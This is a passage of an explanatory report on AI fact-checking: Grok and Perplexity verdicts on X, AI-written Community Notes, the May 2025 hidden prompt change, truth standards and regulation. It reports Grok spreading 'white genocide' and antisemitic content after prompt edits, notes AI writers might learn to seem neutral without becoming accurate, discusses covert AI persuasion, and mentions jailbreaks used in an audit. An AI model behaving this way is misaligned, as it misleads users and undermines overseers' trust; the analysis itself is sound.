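The two bots' disagreements give a more cautious figure. In the February version, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating to 52.6 percent of the posts that both had rated. On 13.6 percent of those posts, one rated the claim true and the other rated it false, so at least one was wrong. Their error rates on these posts must therefore add up to at least 13.6 percent, which is an average of at least 6.8 percent each, or 68,000 wrong verdicts in a million. The real number could be much higher, since this method misses every case in which both bots made the same mistake. It could also be lower for ordinary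 posts if people tend to consult both bots about unusually difficult ones.

### Whether people believe the verdict

In a preregistered experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that reading AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate. The effects were similar in size to those in studies of professional fact-checking. Republicans and Democrats responded differently when told that a fact-check came from Grok, but not when told that it came from Perplexity. On X, Grok's name appears on all its replies, so the polarised result applies there.

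People don't seem to object to AI fact-checks in general. Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, ran three experiments with 3,978 participants and labelled fact-checks as human-written or AI-assisted. The fact-checks helped people tell true claims from false ones under both labels. The reaction to Grok may instead come from its political reputation. That would fit DiGiuseppe and Robison's finding that a warning of political bias weakened ChatGPT's corrections. They did not test Grok, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

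Participants in these experiments also saw fact-checks that they had not requested. People who choose to check a claim may differ, as an earlier study with ChatGPT suggests. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, let some participants decide whether to reveal ChatGPT's verdict on each news headline. When ChatGPT correctly identified a headline as false, those who looked at the verdict were still 29 percentage points more likely to believe the headline than those who didn't. The verdict probably did not cause this. People may have checked the headlines that they already found believable, or people who like to check may be more trusting.

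### When the doubted claim is true

The main part of that study showed how an AI fact-checker can do harm even when it is good at spotting falsehoods. DeVerna and colleagues gave 2,159 Americans 40 real political headlines, half true and half false. Some participants also saw fact-checks from ChatGPT 3.5, others saw ones written by people, and a control group saw none.

ChatGPT correctly called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and was unsure about the other two. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines, calling three true and four false, and was unsure about 13. It often wrote that an event was possible but that it had no information on whether the event had happened.

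When ChatGPT called a true headline false, the share of participants who believed the headline was 12.75 percentage points lower than in the control group. Belief in the two false headlines ChatGPT was unsure about was 9 points higher, but two headlines are too few to show that expressing uncertainty generally increases belief in false headlines. Overall, ChatGPT's fact-checks did not improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. The human fact-checks improved this ability by 18 points, nearly all because people believed more of the true headlines.

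ChatGPT 3.5 is long obsolete, and its accuracy in this study is not evidence of Grok's accuracy today. The study's finding that people believed true news less when an AI wrongly rejected it is still relevant. This danger matters for Grok because Wack and Warren found that people don't ask it only about falsehoods.

In the sample from early 2026, Grok gave a true or false verdict on 19,042 of the questioned posts and judged 51.4 percent of them true. By subject, the share ranged from 49 percent for religion and identity to 58 percent for science and climate. If Grok's verdicts are roughly right, a post that someone doubts enough to ask about is about as likely to be accurate as inaccurate.

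To check the verdicts, Wack and Warren had a Perplexity model with web search assess a sample of 600. Among the claims it could resolve, it agreed with 84 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80 percent of its "false" ones, and it judged the claims in the other 20 percent of "false" verdicts accurate. If that held for all requests, Grok would reject a claim that Perplexity accepted in about 98,000 of every million verdicts (0.486 × 0.202). This too is a count of disagreements rather than of Grok's errors, since Perplexity could be wrong.

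A bot that answers whatever people ask can also confirm true claims, which other fact-checking systems seldom do. Professional fact-checkers choose what to check, and only 8 percent of the verdicts in a database covering 39 organisations were "true". Community Notes contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming that questioned posts were accurate, but X displays only notes that call a post misleading. Wack and Warren cite survey experiments in which fact-checks and media literacy lessons made people doubt true information as well as false, so confirming true claims might be a useful part of correcting misinformation. They did not measure whether anyone believed Grok's confirmations.

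### Why breaking news goes wrong

In June 2025, early in a war between Israel and Iran, an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport in Tel Aviv drew more than 6.8 million views on X. The man who posted it insisted it was real and invited people to ask Grok. Users asked 353 times, and Grok replied 312 times.

DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) compared Grok's replies to users who asked whether a video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Before a Community Note appeared on the post, 31 percent of the replies said that it did. Grok sometimes confirmed the damage and denied it within the same minute, so whether a user got the right answer depended partly on luck. Some replies placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran, and some described captions that were not in the video.

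Accurate news reports contributed to the errors. Iran was firing missiles at Israel, and Grok had access to reliable outlets' coverage of the attacks. When users asked about another AI-generated video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, Grok cited CNN, CBS News and *Newsweek* in concluding that it appeared to be real. Those reports confirmed that strikes had taken place, but not that the video showed one. A person checking the footage would look for its origin or signs of fabrication, and a general news report provides neither.

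Grok's answers about the airport video improved after someone fact-checked it in a Community Note. The note was visible by 2:39 p.m., and Grok began citing it a minute later. It cited the note 67 times as evidence that the video was fake, though it still sometimes told people that the footage seemed real.

Few of the video's viewers would have seen any of these replies. Bobek and colleagues found that an ordinary reply gets a median of 44 impressions. At that rate, the 312 replies would have had about 14,000 impressions, or 0.2 percent of the video's views. Replies under a viral post probably get more, but they would need far more to reach most of its audience.

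Perplexity's account also made errors, and the errors extended beyond video. The New Arab's *AI chatbot Grok shows 'flaws' in fact-checking Israel-Iran conflict* reports that the Grok and Perplexity accounts both confirmed a false rumour that China had sent military cargo planes to Tehran. Grok can answer cautiously, but does not do so reliably. DFRLab found that when people asked about a claim that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel, Grok consistently said it could not verify the claim, in more than 170 replies.

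The same problems returned when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. That day a missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing 160 children and five staff. According to *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it*, by the Persian-language fact-checking organisation Factnameh, Grok told users that real videos from the school showed a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan, and that real photographs of the victims' graves came from Jakarta. ChatGPT had made the same kind of mistake about true headlines, but Grok's errors gave people a reason to deny that children had been killed.

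Answers also varied with the language of the question. Grok described one AI-generated video of falling missiles as real footage of Iranian strikes when users asked in English, and linked it to Gaza when they asked in Arabic. Alex Mahadevan, who runs the digital literacy project MediaWise, told Factnameh that Grok guesses what an image shows partly from the words of the question. He advised people to ask Grok to describe what is visible rather than ask whether the picture is real.

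Factnameh's work later helped correct the record. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counted how often Grok mentioned Factnameh in its replies. The number rose from three on the day before the war to 147 on its first day and 214 on its second, and reached 560 across 17 languages by the ceasefire on 8 April. Many of these replies concerned the Minab school. ASL19 publishes Factnameh, so it has an interest in showing Factnameh's influence, and the count doesn't show how many replies were correct. Still, the pattern matches what happened when the Community Note appeared in 2025.

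Neither organisation measured how often Grok was wrong over the whole war. Full Fact's trial asked Grok and other models the same questions, which allows a rough comparison. Grok appears in 26 of the 39 errors and ChatGPT in nine. Several of the 39 were about the war, including one in which Grok identified a fire near Glasgow's main railway station as a missile attack on Tel Aviv. Full Fact used the developer interface, so the bot on X may have performed differently.

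Grok could also replace one error with another. After Full Fact corrected a quotation that Grok had wrongly attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, Grok dropped the quotation but then claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor.

Grok's wartime failures don't show that it is equally unreliable on other subjects, because war footage is especially hard to check and is a small part of what people ask about. In Wack and Warren's sample, 90 percent of the answered requests concerned the truth of a stated claim, and only 5 percent were mainly about whether an image or video was authentic. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Who gets Grokked the most?*, advises against trusting Grok on fast-moving news or images of conflict, but reads the research as showing that its verdicts may be right more often than wrong overall.

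Chatbots may be unable to retrieve some published fact-checks. ASL19 cites a global survey in which 14.6 percent of fact-checking organisations blocked AI companies' web crawlers, and another 22.6 percent did not know whether they did.

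## AI-written notes rated by people who usually disagree

Grok's replies appear on X without anyone checking them first. Community Notes, the platform's other correction system, also accepts AI-written text, but X displays a note only after people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. AI writers joined in September 2025. A year later, six AI accounts operated by X wrote 55 percent of all displayed notes, according to DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*. Raters generally like AI notes at least as much as human ones. But they rate helpfulness, and researchers have checked on only a few topics whether notes approved by both sides are more likely to be accurate.

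### From a doubtful post to a displayed note

Any X user with a verified phone number can request a note on a post. Chuai, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Request a Note*, studied 98,685 English-language posts with at least five requests each, which was then the threshold for X to alert its most successful contributors. Just over half of the posts got a note, but contributors would probably have written most of those notes without the requests. Political posts were less likely to get a note.

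Human contributors can write a note on any post, while AI writers choose from lists of posts that users have questioned, including posts where someone has asked Grok "is this true?" *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, by Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes for X, describes the rules. A new AI writer must pass automatic checks on its latest 50 notes for working links, abuse and opinionated wording. X then sets a daily limit based on the writer's hit rate, the share of its notes that raters find helpful minus the share they reject. A hit rate of 10 percent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 percent allows 500.

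Volunteers then rate the note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). An algorithm uses these ratings to display the note, reject it or leave it waiting for more ratings. The result can change for two weeks, after which X locks it. X displays roughly one note in ten.

### How the algorithm scores a note

Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the model at the centre of the algorithm:

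predicted rating = overall average + rater leniency + note helpfulness + (rater viewpoint × note viewpoint)

The algorithm chooses the values that bring the predicted ratings closest to the real ones. It uses no information about anyone's politics, but it assigns similar viewpoints to people who tend to rate notes alike. In practice, raters with negative viewpoints are mostly left-leaning and those with positive viewpoints are mostly right-leaning. To appear on a post, a note must have a helpfulness of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and pass further checks.

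Suppose the overall average is 0.2, all raters have a leniency of 0, and viewpoints are −1 on the left and +1 on the right. A hundred people rate each of two notes.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 95 of 95 | 45 of 50 |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 0 of 5 | 45 of 50 |
| All raters who find it helpful | 95% | 90% |
| Note viewpoint | −0.5 | 0 |
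| Note helpfulness | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Displayed? | No | Yes |

These values reproduce the average rating that each side gave note A:

left: 0.2 + 0.3 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1

right: 0.2 + 0.3 + (1 × −0.5) = 0

For note B, the prediction is 0.2 + 0.7 + 0 = 0.9 on both sides. More people liked note A, but the model attributes much of their approval to a shared viewpoint, so approval from another thousand left-leaning people would not raise note A's helpfulness.

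The example leaves out a penalty that lowers the score of notes with few ratings. As Laprevotte explains, the penalty works as if every note began with about nine extra ratings that gave it no support:

helpfulness score = average support × number of ratings ÷ (number of ratings + 9)

Average support is what remains of the ratings after subtracting the overall average, the raters' leniency and the effect of viewpoint. Note B's average support is 0.7. It would score 0.25 with five ratings, 0.40 with 12 and 0.64 with 100, even though its text and average support stayed the same.

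This penalty stops a few friends from getting a note displayed, but it also holds back good notes that few people see. Laprevotte examined 529,847 waiting notes that failed only on the helpfulness score. A third would pass if they received enough further ratings like the ones they already had. Many never will, because 69 percent of the older notes in this group received no eligible ratings after their first three days. Laprevotte proposes displaying a note once its ratings are stronger than those of several notes X has displayed. In a replay of past data, this rule displayed 35,945 notes that X had not.

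### A field test of an AI writer

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. For each post that users had flagged, the model Grok-4-fast searched the web and X for evidence, with instructions to look for sources from the left, centre and right. It also read the replies for signs that the post was a joke. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then decided whether to write a note. It skipped 29.0 percent of posts as unlikely to mislead anyone and another 6.9 percent for lack of evidence.

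For the remaining posts, GPT-5-mini drafted a note of fewer than 280 characters with at least one link. Automatic filters checked the links and the length, and one of X's models checked for opinionated wording. The AI writer never received other people's notes. The system published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Li and Bakker compared them with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings from 42,521 people.

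| | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of helpful ratings, left-leaning raters | 79.6% | 68.1% |
| Average share of helpful ratings, centrist raters | 89.6% | 76.8% |
| Average share of helpful ratings, right-leaning raters | 73.1% | 67.5% |
| Median number of ratings | 22 | 51 |
| Displayed publicly | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Rejected as not helpful | 1.12% | 4.13% |

After allowing for differences between individual raters and notes, Li and Bakker estimated that centrists rated AI notes about 10 percentage points higher. The advantage shrank towards the extremes, and faster on the right:

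AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087 × viewpoint − 0.190 × viewpoint²

The AI notes' advantage is still 10 points among raters with a viewpoint of −0.5, but it is only about 1 point at +0.5, and beyond roughly +0.55 raters favour the human notes.

The gap was also small when the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post. The two ratings were equal in 71.0 percent of these comparisons, the AI note was rated higher in 15.8 percent, and the human note was rated higher in 13.2 percent. Part of the 10-point advantage may therefore come from differences in who rated which notes.

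X displayed fewer of the AI notes even though raters liked them better, and late submission explains much of this. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, while humans could write at once. On the 814 posts with both kinds of note, 66 percent of the human notes came first, so they had longer to collect ratings. By Laprevotte's formula, the average support a note needs to be displayed falls from 0.56 with 22 ratings to 0.47 with 51.

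When Li and Bakker compared only notes written within an hour of each other, X had displayed 21.6 percent of the AI notes and 22.8 percent of the human ones, a difference that could easily be chance. With only 190 AI notes and 215 human ones, the comparison can't rule out a modest difference in either direction. Among notes with at least 30 ratings, the shares were 27.9 percent for AI notes and 27.0 percent for human ones. But only 42 percent of AI notes got that many ratings, compared with 64 percent of human notes, and those AI notes may have been unusually good.

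R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* appears to contradict these results. It covers all 24 active AI writers from September 2025 to March 2026 and reports that X displayed 18.0 percent of their notes, compared with 8.9 percent of human notes. But the human figure includes notes on any post on X, and human notes on the posts in Li and Bakker's trial succeeded at about twice that rate. Much of the AI advantage in the R Street figures may therefore come from the posts that X offers to AI writers, which users have already flagged as doubtful.

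Raters can also tag a note with reasons for their rating. In the field trial, they were more likely to credit AI notes than human ones with good sources, and less likely to call them argumentative or biased. But they were more likely to call AI notes unnecessary. Among ratings below "helpful", 36.6 percent of those on AI notes had this tag, compared with 25.7 percent of those on human notes. R Street gives the example of a note that correctly identified where a meme character came from but missed that the post was a joke.

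The AI writer did best on health, where its advantage was 17 points, and on conspiracy theories and pseudoscience, where it was about 15. It had no clear advantage on AI-generated images and video, which it lacked the tools to detect.

### What human feedback does to an AI draft

Since February 2026, contributors have also been able to suggest changes to AI notes. When one of X's more successful contributors flags a post, Grok drafts a note, other contributors rate and comment on it, and Grok may then write a new version. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions written by early May, on 10,600 posts.

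Grok adopted 37.7 percent of the suggestions that criticised a source and 31.3 percent of those about wording, but only 1.2 percent of those that expressed a moral or personal judgement. Final versions scored higher than first drafts, and notes with more revisions improved more. Suggestions from raters with extreme viewpoints were associated with smaller improvements.

This doesn't prove that the feedback caused the improvement. The lowest-scoring drafts gained the most, which would also happen if their early scores were partly bad luck. To separate the effect of feedback from luck, researchers would need to compare these notes with similar drafts that Grok revised without human suggestions.

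X displayed only 1.8 percent of these collaborative notes, compared with 14.1 percent of other AI notes and 9.0 percent of human notes from the same period. A shortage of raters probably explains much of the difference. The median collaborative note had five raters across all its versions, and only 41 percent of the people who rated a first version also rated the second. To be displayed, a note with five ratings would need average support of 1.12, but the highest possible rating is 1. About three-quarters of the posts had no other note, so collaborative notes could widen coverage if more people rated them.

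### Whether displayed notes slow a false post

Miller and colleagues cite two studies of how notes affect sharing. In one, reposts fell by 46 percent after a note appeared. In the other, notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62 percent on average and roughly doubled the odds that the person who wrote the post deleted it. Both studies predate AI note writers, but their results probably apply to AI notes if readers respond to the text and not to who wrote it.

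The effect on a post's total spread is much smaller because notes usually appear late. Laprevotte cites research showing that a note typically becomes visible after about 80 percent of a post's engagement has happened. If a note cuts the remaining 20 percent by 46 to 62 percent, it prevents only 9 to 12 percent of the total. This is consistent with another study Laprevotte cites, which found that introducing Community Notes reduced overall engagement with misinformation only to a limited extent.

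AI could shorten the delay. In *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied 1,841 misleading posts and found that contributors wrote the first note a median of 9.7 hours after the post. Ordinary users had usually disputed it in a comment within about six minutes. By June 2026, a tenth of the posts in the largest list for AI writers reached it within nine minutes, but the median was still about three hours.

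If notes appeared after half of a post's engagement instead of after 80 percent, the same reductions would prevent 23 to 31 percent of the total. But writing notes faster removes only part of the delay, because raters still have to reach a verdict, which took a median of about six hours for both AI and human notes in the R Street data. Fewer reposts also don't show that readers believed the correction.

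### Where both sides can be wrong

Requiring approval from raters in both parties should remove many partisan errors, including those of an AI writer that leans one way. A Democrat may overlook a mistake in a note that embarrasses a Republican, but Republican raters have a strong motive to look for it.

The best evidence that approved notes are accurate is a study, cited by Miller and colleagues, which found that 97 percent of notes about COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate. Vaccines are a demanding subject because they are politically divisive, but the large body of published research that contributors can cite makes accuracy easier. Those notes were written before AI writers joined.

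Li and Bakker measured whether raters approved of AI notes but did not have experts check them for accuracy. The websites cited by the AI writer were more reliable on average than those cited by humans, scoring 3.48 compared with 3.21 on a scale from 0 to 5. But a note can cite a reliable website and still be inaccurate, a problem Xu and colleagues found in Google's AI Overviews.

The scoring formula does not measure truth. If note B in the example were false but neither side noticed, its helpfulness would still be 0.7. Early in the pandemic, a note "correcting" someone who said that COVID-19 spread through the air could have won approval from both sides, because the scientific consensus was wrong. Raters may also miss an outdated fact, or an invented detail about an obscure subject on which neither party has an opinion. Cross-party approval offers little protection against these errors,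 and AI models are prone to them.

The incentives for AI writers could make this worse. X lets AI writers submit more notes per day if their notes win approval, and it trained one of its own models on past ratings to write notes that people find helpful. Such a model may learn to sound neutral and well sourced without becoming more accurate. Participants in the bunking experiments preferred the AI that misled them, but they heard only one side. The raters of a note include people who would like to prove it wrong.

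Requiring cross-party approval also keeps accurate notes from appearing. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a rumour that officials had rigged the count against Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. It began with screenshots of the Associated Press website taken while the agency was updating its totals. The agency, the state's governor and law enforcement officials disputed the rumour. Humans and AI writers submitted notes, but none won enough support from both sides to appear.

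AI may do somewhat better than people on such subjects. In the R Street data, X displayed 15.8 percent of AI notes on politics and 5.7 percent of human ones, although part of this gap probably comes from the choice of posts. A post without a note may still be false, and on a bitterly disputed subject the lack of a note is almost no evidence of whether the post is accurate.

Organised groups can exploit the rule too. Laprevotte cites simulations in which 5 to 20 percent of raters, acting together, could keep chosen notes from appearing, and research showing that accounts could gain influence by pretending to agree across party lines.

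### When AI writes most of the notes

AI's share of displayed notes grew quickly. In late 2025, eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10 percent of the notes visible each day, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. A bot was already the most prolific contributor that November (Mantzarlis, 2025, *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes*). Indicator found that eight AI contributors were writing 50.3 percent of displayed notes by May 2026.

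At first, AI notes seem to have added to human ones without replacing them. People wrote between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month from September 2025 to March 2026, with no clear decline. The later figures are less reassuring. Miller and colleagues report that the daily number of displayed notes rose by 86 percent in the year after AI writers joined. If X's accounts wrote 55 percent of the new total, everyone else wrote at most 84 notes for every 100 that humans had written before:

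186 × 0.45 ≈ 84

The number of displayed notes written by humans therefore seems to have fallen by at least 16 percent, though the two sources cover slightly different periods. AI may not be the main cause. Indicator reported that the number of people writing notes each month had mostly declined during 2025, before AI notes were common.

AI could still discourage new contributors. Laprevotte cites a study in which people were far more likely to write another note if X displayed their first. By June 2026, X's AI had written the earliest surviving note on 60 percent of the posts where both it and another writer proposed one, so newcomers may have fewer chances of an early success. On 42 percent of posts with a displayed note, no human had proposed one. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI note and found it good enough. Some may instead have decided that writing their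 own was pointless.

Losing human writers would also weaken the check on AI-written notes. A competing human note can alert raters to a fact that the AI missed, and without one they have to find the mistake themselves. Some may ask Grok, which 2.6 percent of the human notes in Li and Bakker's trial cited as a source. But X's AI writers run on versions of Grok, so Grok's answer could repeat the note's error.

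The supply of raters is limited too. DiResta reports that 88 percent of notes are stuck waiting for more ratings. That share has been fairly stable for three years, so AI does not appear to have overwhelmed the raters so far. AI notes have also needed fewer ratings for each displayed note, about 304 compared with 908 for human notes. But raters marked AI notes as unnecessary 277,282 times in seven months, which R Street Institute estimates took 6,900 hours of volunteers' time.

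X's AI writer saves raters' time by filtering out most of its drafts before submission. It also saves time by deleting notes that seem unlikely to succeed, sometimes after only three ratings. This could also remove accurate notes on subjects such as election fraud, where early ratings from one side may predict that a note will fail however good its evidence is.

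## Who decides what the AI treats as true

An operator can change what a chatbot tells all of its users by editing a few lines of its system prompt. In the bunking experiments, the instructions determined which side GPT-4o argued. In exploratory analyses, Costello and colleagues found that the conversations also shifted belief in theories they had not covered, in the direction the AI had argued. A newspaper owner who wants to slant the news needs the cooperation of reporters and editors, some of whom may refuse, while changing a system prompt may take only one employee with access to it.

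### The Grok episode of May 2025

On 14 May 2025, an xAI employee changed Grok's instructions. That day, Newsday (2025) reports, Grok answered questions on X about baseball, video games and the return of the HBO name with remarks on "white genocide" in South Africa, the unfounded claim that the country's white farmers face extermination. When Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent it a photograph from a dog show and asked "is this true?", Grok replied about attacks on white farmers. Chatbots normally vary their answers, but these made nearly identical points. Golbeck concluded that someone had hard-coded the response and that it appeared far more often than intended.

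Grok also told users that it had instructions to "accept the narrative" of white genocide, according to Fortune (2025). This was weak evidence, because chatbots can invent explanations for their own behaviour. But late on 15 May, xAI confirmed that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* notes that the company gave few details and that Musk, who was born in South Africa, often posts similar claims. That explains why people suspected him, but it isn't evidence that he ordered the change. The Decoder (2025) reports that Grok also questioned the accepted death toll of the Holocaust, and that xAI had not said whether the same change was responsible.

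xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and to stop employees from changing them without review. It already had a review process, which the employee had bypassed. In February 2025, the company had also blamed an employee when Grok received instructions to suppress criticism of Musk and President Trump.

Despite the reforms, Grok failed again in July 2025, when it posted antisemitic remarks. xAI blamed a system prompt that told it "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The software developer Willison wrote in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this text was missing from xAI's published prompt history. Willison recommended that xAI publish each new prompt automatically when it goes into use.

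Users caught the May change within hours because it was clumsy and because Grok's replies on X are public, so people could compare them. In private chats, each user would have seen only one strange answer. A more careful operator could also hide a change better. In the eight-week field experiment on basic income, Velez and colleagues had a second model check each mention of the policy and delete closing paragraphs where the mention seemed forced.

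Because those hidden arguments had so little effect, Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to persuade people openly to have much influence, which would be easier to regulate and more likely to anger customers. That conclusion is less reassuring when users raise the subject themselves. If someone asks whether the moon landing was real, the operator can change the answer without having to steer the conversation.

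### Should a chatbot take sides?

The case for building AI to favour truth starts from the fact that some claims have far better evidence than others. A chatbot that gave equal space to both sides of the moon-landing question would leave users thinking that experts are divided, even if every sentence were accurate. An operator also can't avoid influencing what users believe, because it chooses the training text, the search system and the subjects the model refuses to discuss. If the operator does nothing beyond that, the chatbot's answers may depend on who has published the most pages, which favours groups such as the Pravda network.

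The main objection is about who would decide what counts as true. A chatbot trained to side with official accounts would have been wrong about Watergate and, early in the pandemic, about how COVID-19 spread. AI companies also have their own interests. Velez and colleagues chose basic income as a topic partly because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, chairs a nonprofit that studies it. They think an AI company is more likely to steer users towards policies it favours than to try to influence their views on a subject such as abortion, in which it has no evident stake.

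A shared standard would also produce shared errors. Suppose ten companies have equal numbers of users, and each company's chatbot is wrong about one contested claim in 20. If the companies make their mistakes independently, the chance that more than half of all users get a wrong answer about a given claim is about 3 in a million. If all ten follow the same standard and make the same mistakes, the chance is 1 in 20. The average number of misinformed users is the same in both cases, but with a single standard no chatbot contradicts the error, so people are less likely to discover it. Real chatbots' mistakes partly overlap, because the chatbots learn from much of the same text.

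Supporters can reply that favouring truth doesn't require deferring to officials. Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, without telling it which theories were false. The instruction reduced its persuasiveness far more when it argued for a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one. Outsiders can check compliance with such a rule claim by claim, without first agreeing on whether the theory is true. Unlike a ban on promoting any conspiracy theory, the rule would also allow a model to argue that the Watergate cover-up was real, provided it had accurate evidence.

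Critics can answer that someone still has to decide which evidence is reliable. In the prompts it published after the May episode, xAI told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media". This would have been good advice about Watergate, but it could also encourage a model to take seriously the claim that the moon landing was a hoax. The result depends on how the model weighs evidence, which a sentence in a prompt does not determine.

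This reply is strong for a shooting that happened yesterday, because officials may be almost the only source. It is much weaker for the moon landing, because laboratories in many countries have examined the rocks and the Soviet Union had strong reasons to expose a fake. A chatbot can therefore be firm about some claims and tentative about others, as long as its confidence depends on the amount of independent evidence and not on the rank of the person making the claim.

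### Persuading people who have not asked

Even an accurate AI can manipulate people if it hides what it is doing. People can judge its arguments fairly when they know it is trying to persuade them, have agreed to listen and can leave at any time.

A debunker seems to lose little persuasiveness by announcing its aim, since doing so made no detectable difference in *Just the facts*. It may lose more by admitting that it is an AI, because the supposed humans in the study by Ballot and colleagues were more persuasive. An operator who cares only about results therefore has a motive to hide that the debunker is an AI, and a disclosure rule matters most where disclosure makes the tool less effective.

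Participants in the trials had agreed to take part in research, and the researchers corrected anyone the AI had deliberately misled. Ordinary users have neither protection, though they do consent to a conversation by opening a chat. The debunking bot proposed for believers' online forums would start conversations without even that consent. To respect the forums' members, the bot would have to use its first message to identify itself as an AI, name its operator, state its aim and ask whether the person wants to talk. If the person doesn't answer, the bot should not write again.

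A personal assistant that brings up a theory its user mentioned months ago is harder to justify. The user may have revealed the belief while asking for help with something else, and leaving may mean giving up an assistant that knows their work and preferences. To make switching easier, Velez and colleagues asked participants who already used AI to bring a handoff document from their old assistant. Correcting a false claim is easier to justify when the claim matters to the user's request. If a student wants help with an essay about how NASA staged the moon landing, pointing out the error is part of helping.

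Community Notes also appear without the reader's consent, but they leave people freer because everyone sees the same short text, raters can reject it, and readers can scroll past it. A private message written to address one person's doubts may persuade better, but nobody else can check whether it is fair.

### Published prompts and outside audits

*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, proposed that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that a system could feasibly have recognised as too likely to be false. Independent institutions would test systems before and after release. Evans and colleagues also warned that political interests could capture those institutions and use them for censorship or propaganda.

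Publishing system prompts is a more modest check, and companies do it unevenly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI's public collection covered its Grok 4 and Grok 3 chatbots, the Grok bot on X, and text xAI adds to requests made through its developer interface. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba published no system prompts for the models the report reviewed. In April 2026, however, Willison (2026) called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts for its chat products.

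The two accounts of xAI conflict, possibly because the company had stopped updating its collection. About a year after xAI opened the collection, SourcePulse's tracking page for it, *grok-prompts*, listed the latest change as six months old. The same page also describes the collection as actively updated, so this is weak evidence.

A published prompt also shows only what the company says it is using, as the missing text in July 2025 demonstrated. It doesn't show how the model was trained or how it chooses its sources. Audits avoid part of this problem by testing the model's answers directly.

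Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, ran one such audit before the US midterm elections of November 2026. It asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 races and required a single name. According to Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92 percent of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 percent. The two models agreed in fewer than a tenth of the races.

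Convovo ran its test through the developer interface, but the consumer apps refused to answer the same question. OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect what people experience in ChatGPT. Parikh replied that the apps gave largely the same recommendations after simple jailbreaks. A choice of candidate has no correct answer, so the audit measured political leaning, not accuracy. However, a leaning this strong could also affect which facts a model presents.

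The cause of Grok's leaning is harder to establish. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases without web access, which suggests that much of its leaning came from the pages it searched for. The researchers also noticed additional hidden instructions in some requests to Grok. An outside programmer who writes a system prompt may therefore not control everything the model reads. Only the company can show auditors the complete instructions, the search settings and the training methods.

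### What the law requires

The United States and the European Union have written rules related to accuracy, but these rules don't require companies to give the public true answers.

| Rule | Whom it covers | What it requires | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14319 | Federal agencies that buy LLMs | Buying only "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral models | Signed July 2025 |
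| US budget office memo M-26-04 | The same agencies, except for national security systems | Contract terms, documents from vendors and a way to report violations | Issued December 2025, expires after two years unless extended |
| US General Services Administration (GSA) clause | Contractors that supply LLMs under contracts with the clause | "Reasonable efforts" to make factual answers accurate | Effective date of 19 October 2026, formal rulemaking to follow |
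| EU Digital Services Act | Very large platforms and search engines, now including ChatGPT | Risk assessments, measures to reduce risks and independent audits | ChatGPT's stricter duties begin around the end of the year |

The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) requires models to be truthful about factual questions and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Supporters and critics of a truth standard could both accept that. The order's stated purpose is more contentious. It cites a real failure of accuracy, an image model that changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings, but it also lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts of an ideology that it says distorts AI output. Social scientists study both with data and disagree about them. A government that defines truth-seeking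 this way may make models less likely to report some of the evidence, which is the kind of political capture Evans and colleagues feared.

The order's second principle forbids developers from deliberately building partisan judgements into a model unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing its system prompt. A slanted prompt might therefore satisfy the second principle if the company published it, although false answers would still violate the first.

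Compliance depends heavily on vendors' own documents. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) requires agencies to request a usage policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides and a channel for complaints. Asking about system prompts and bias tests is optional. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

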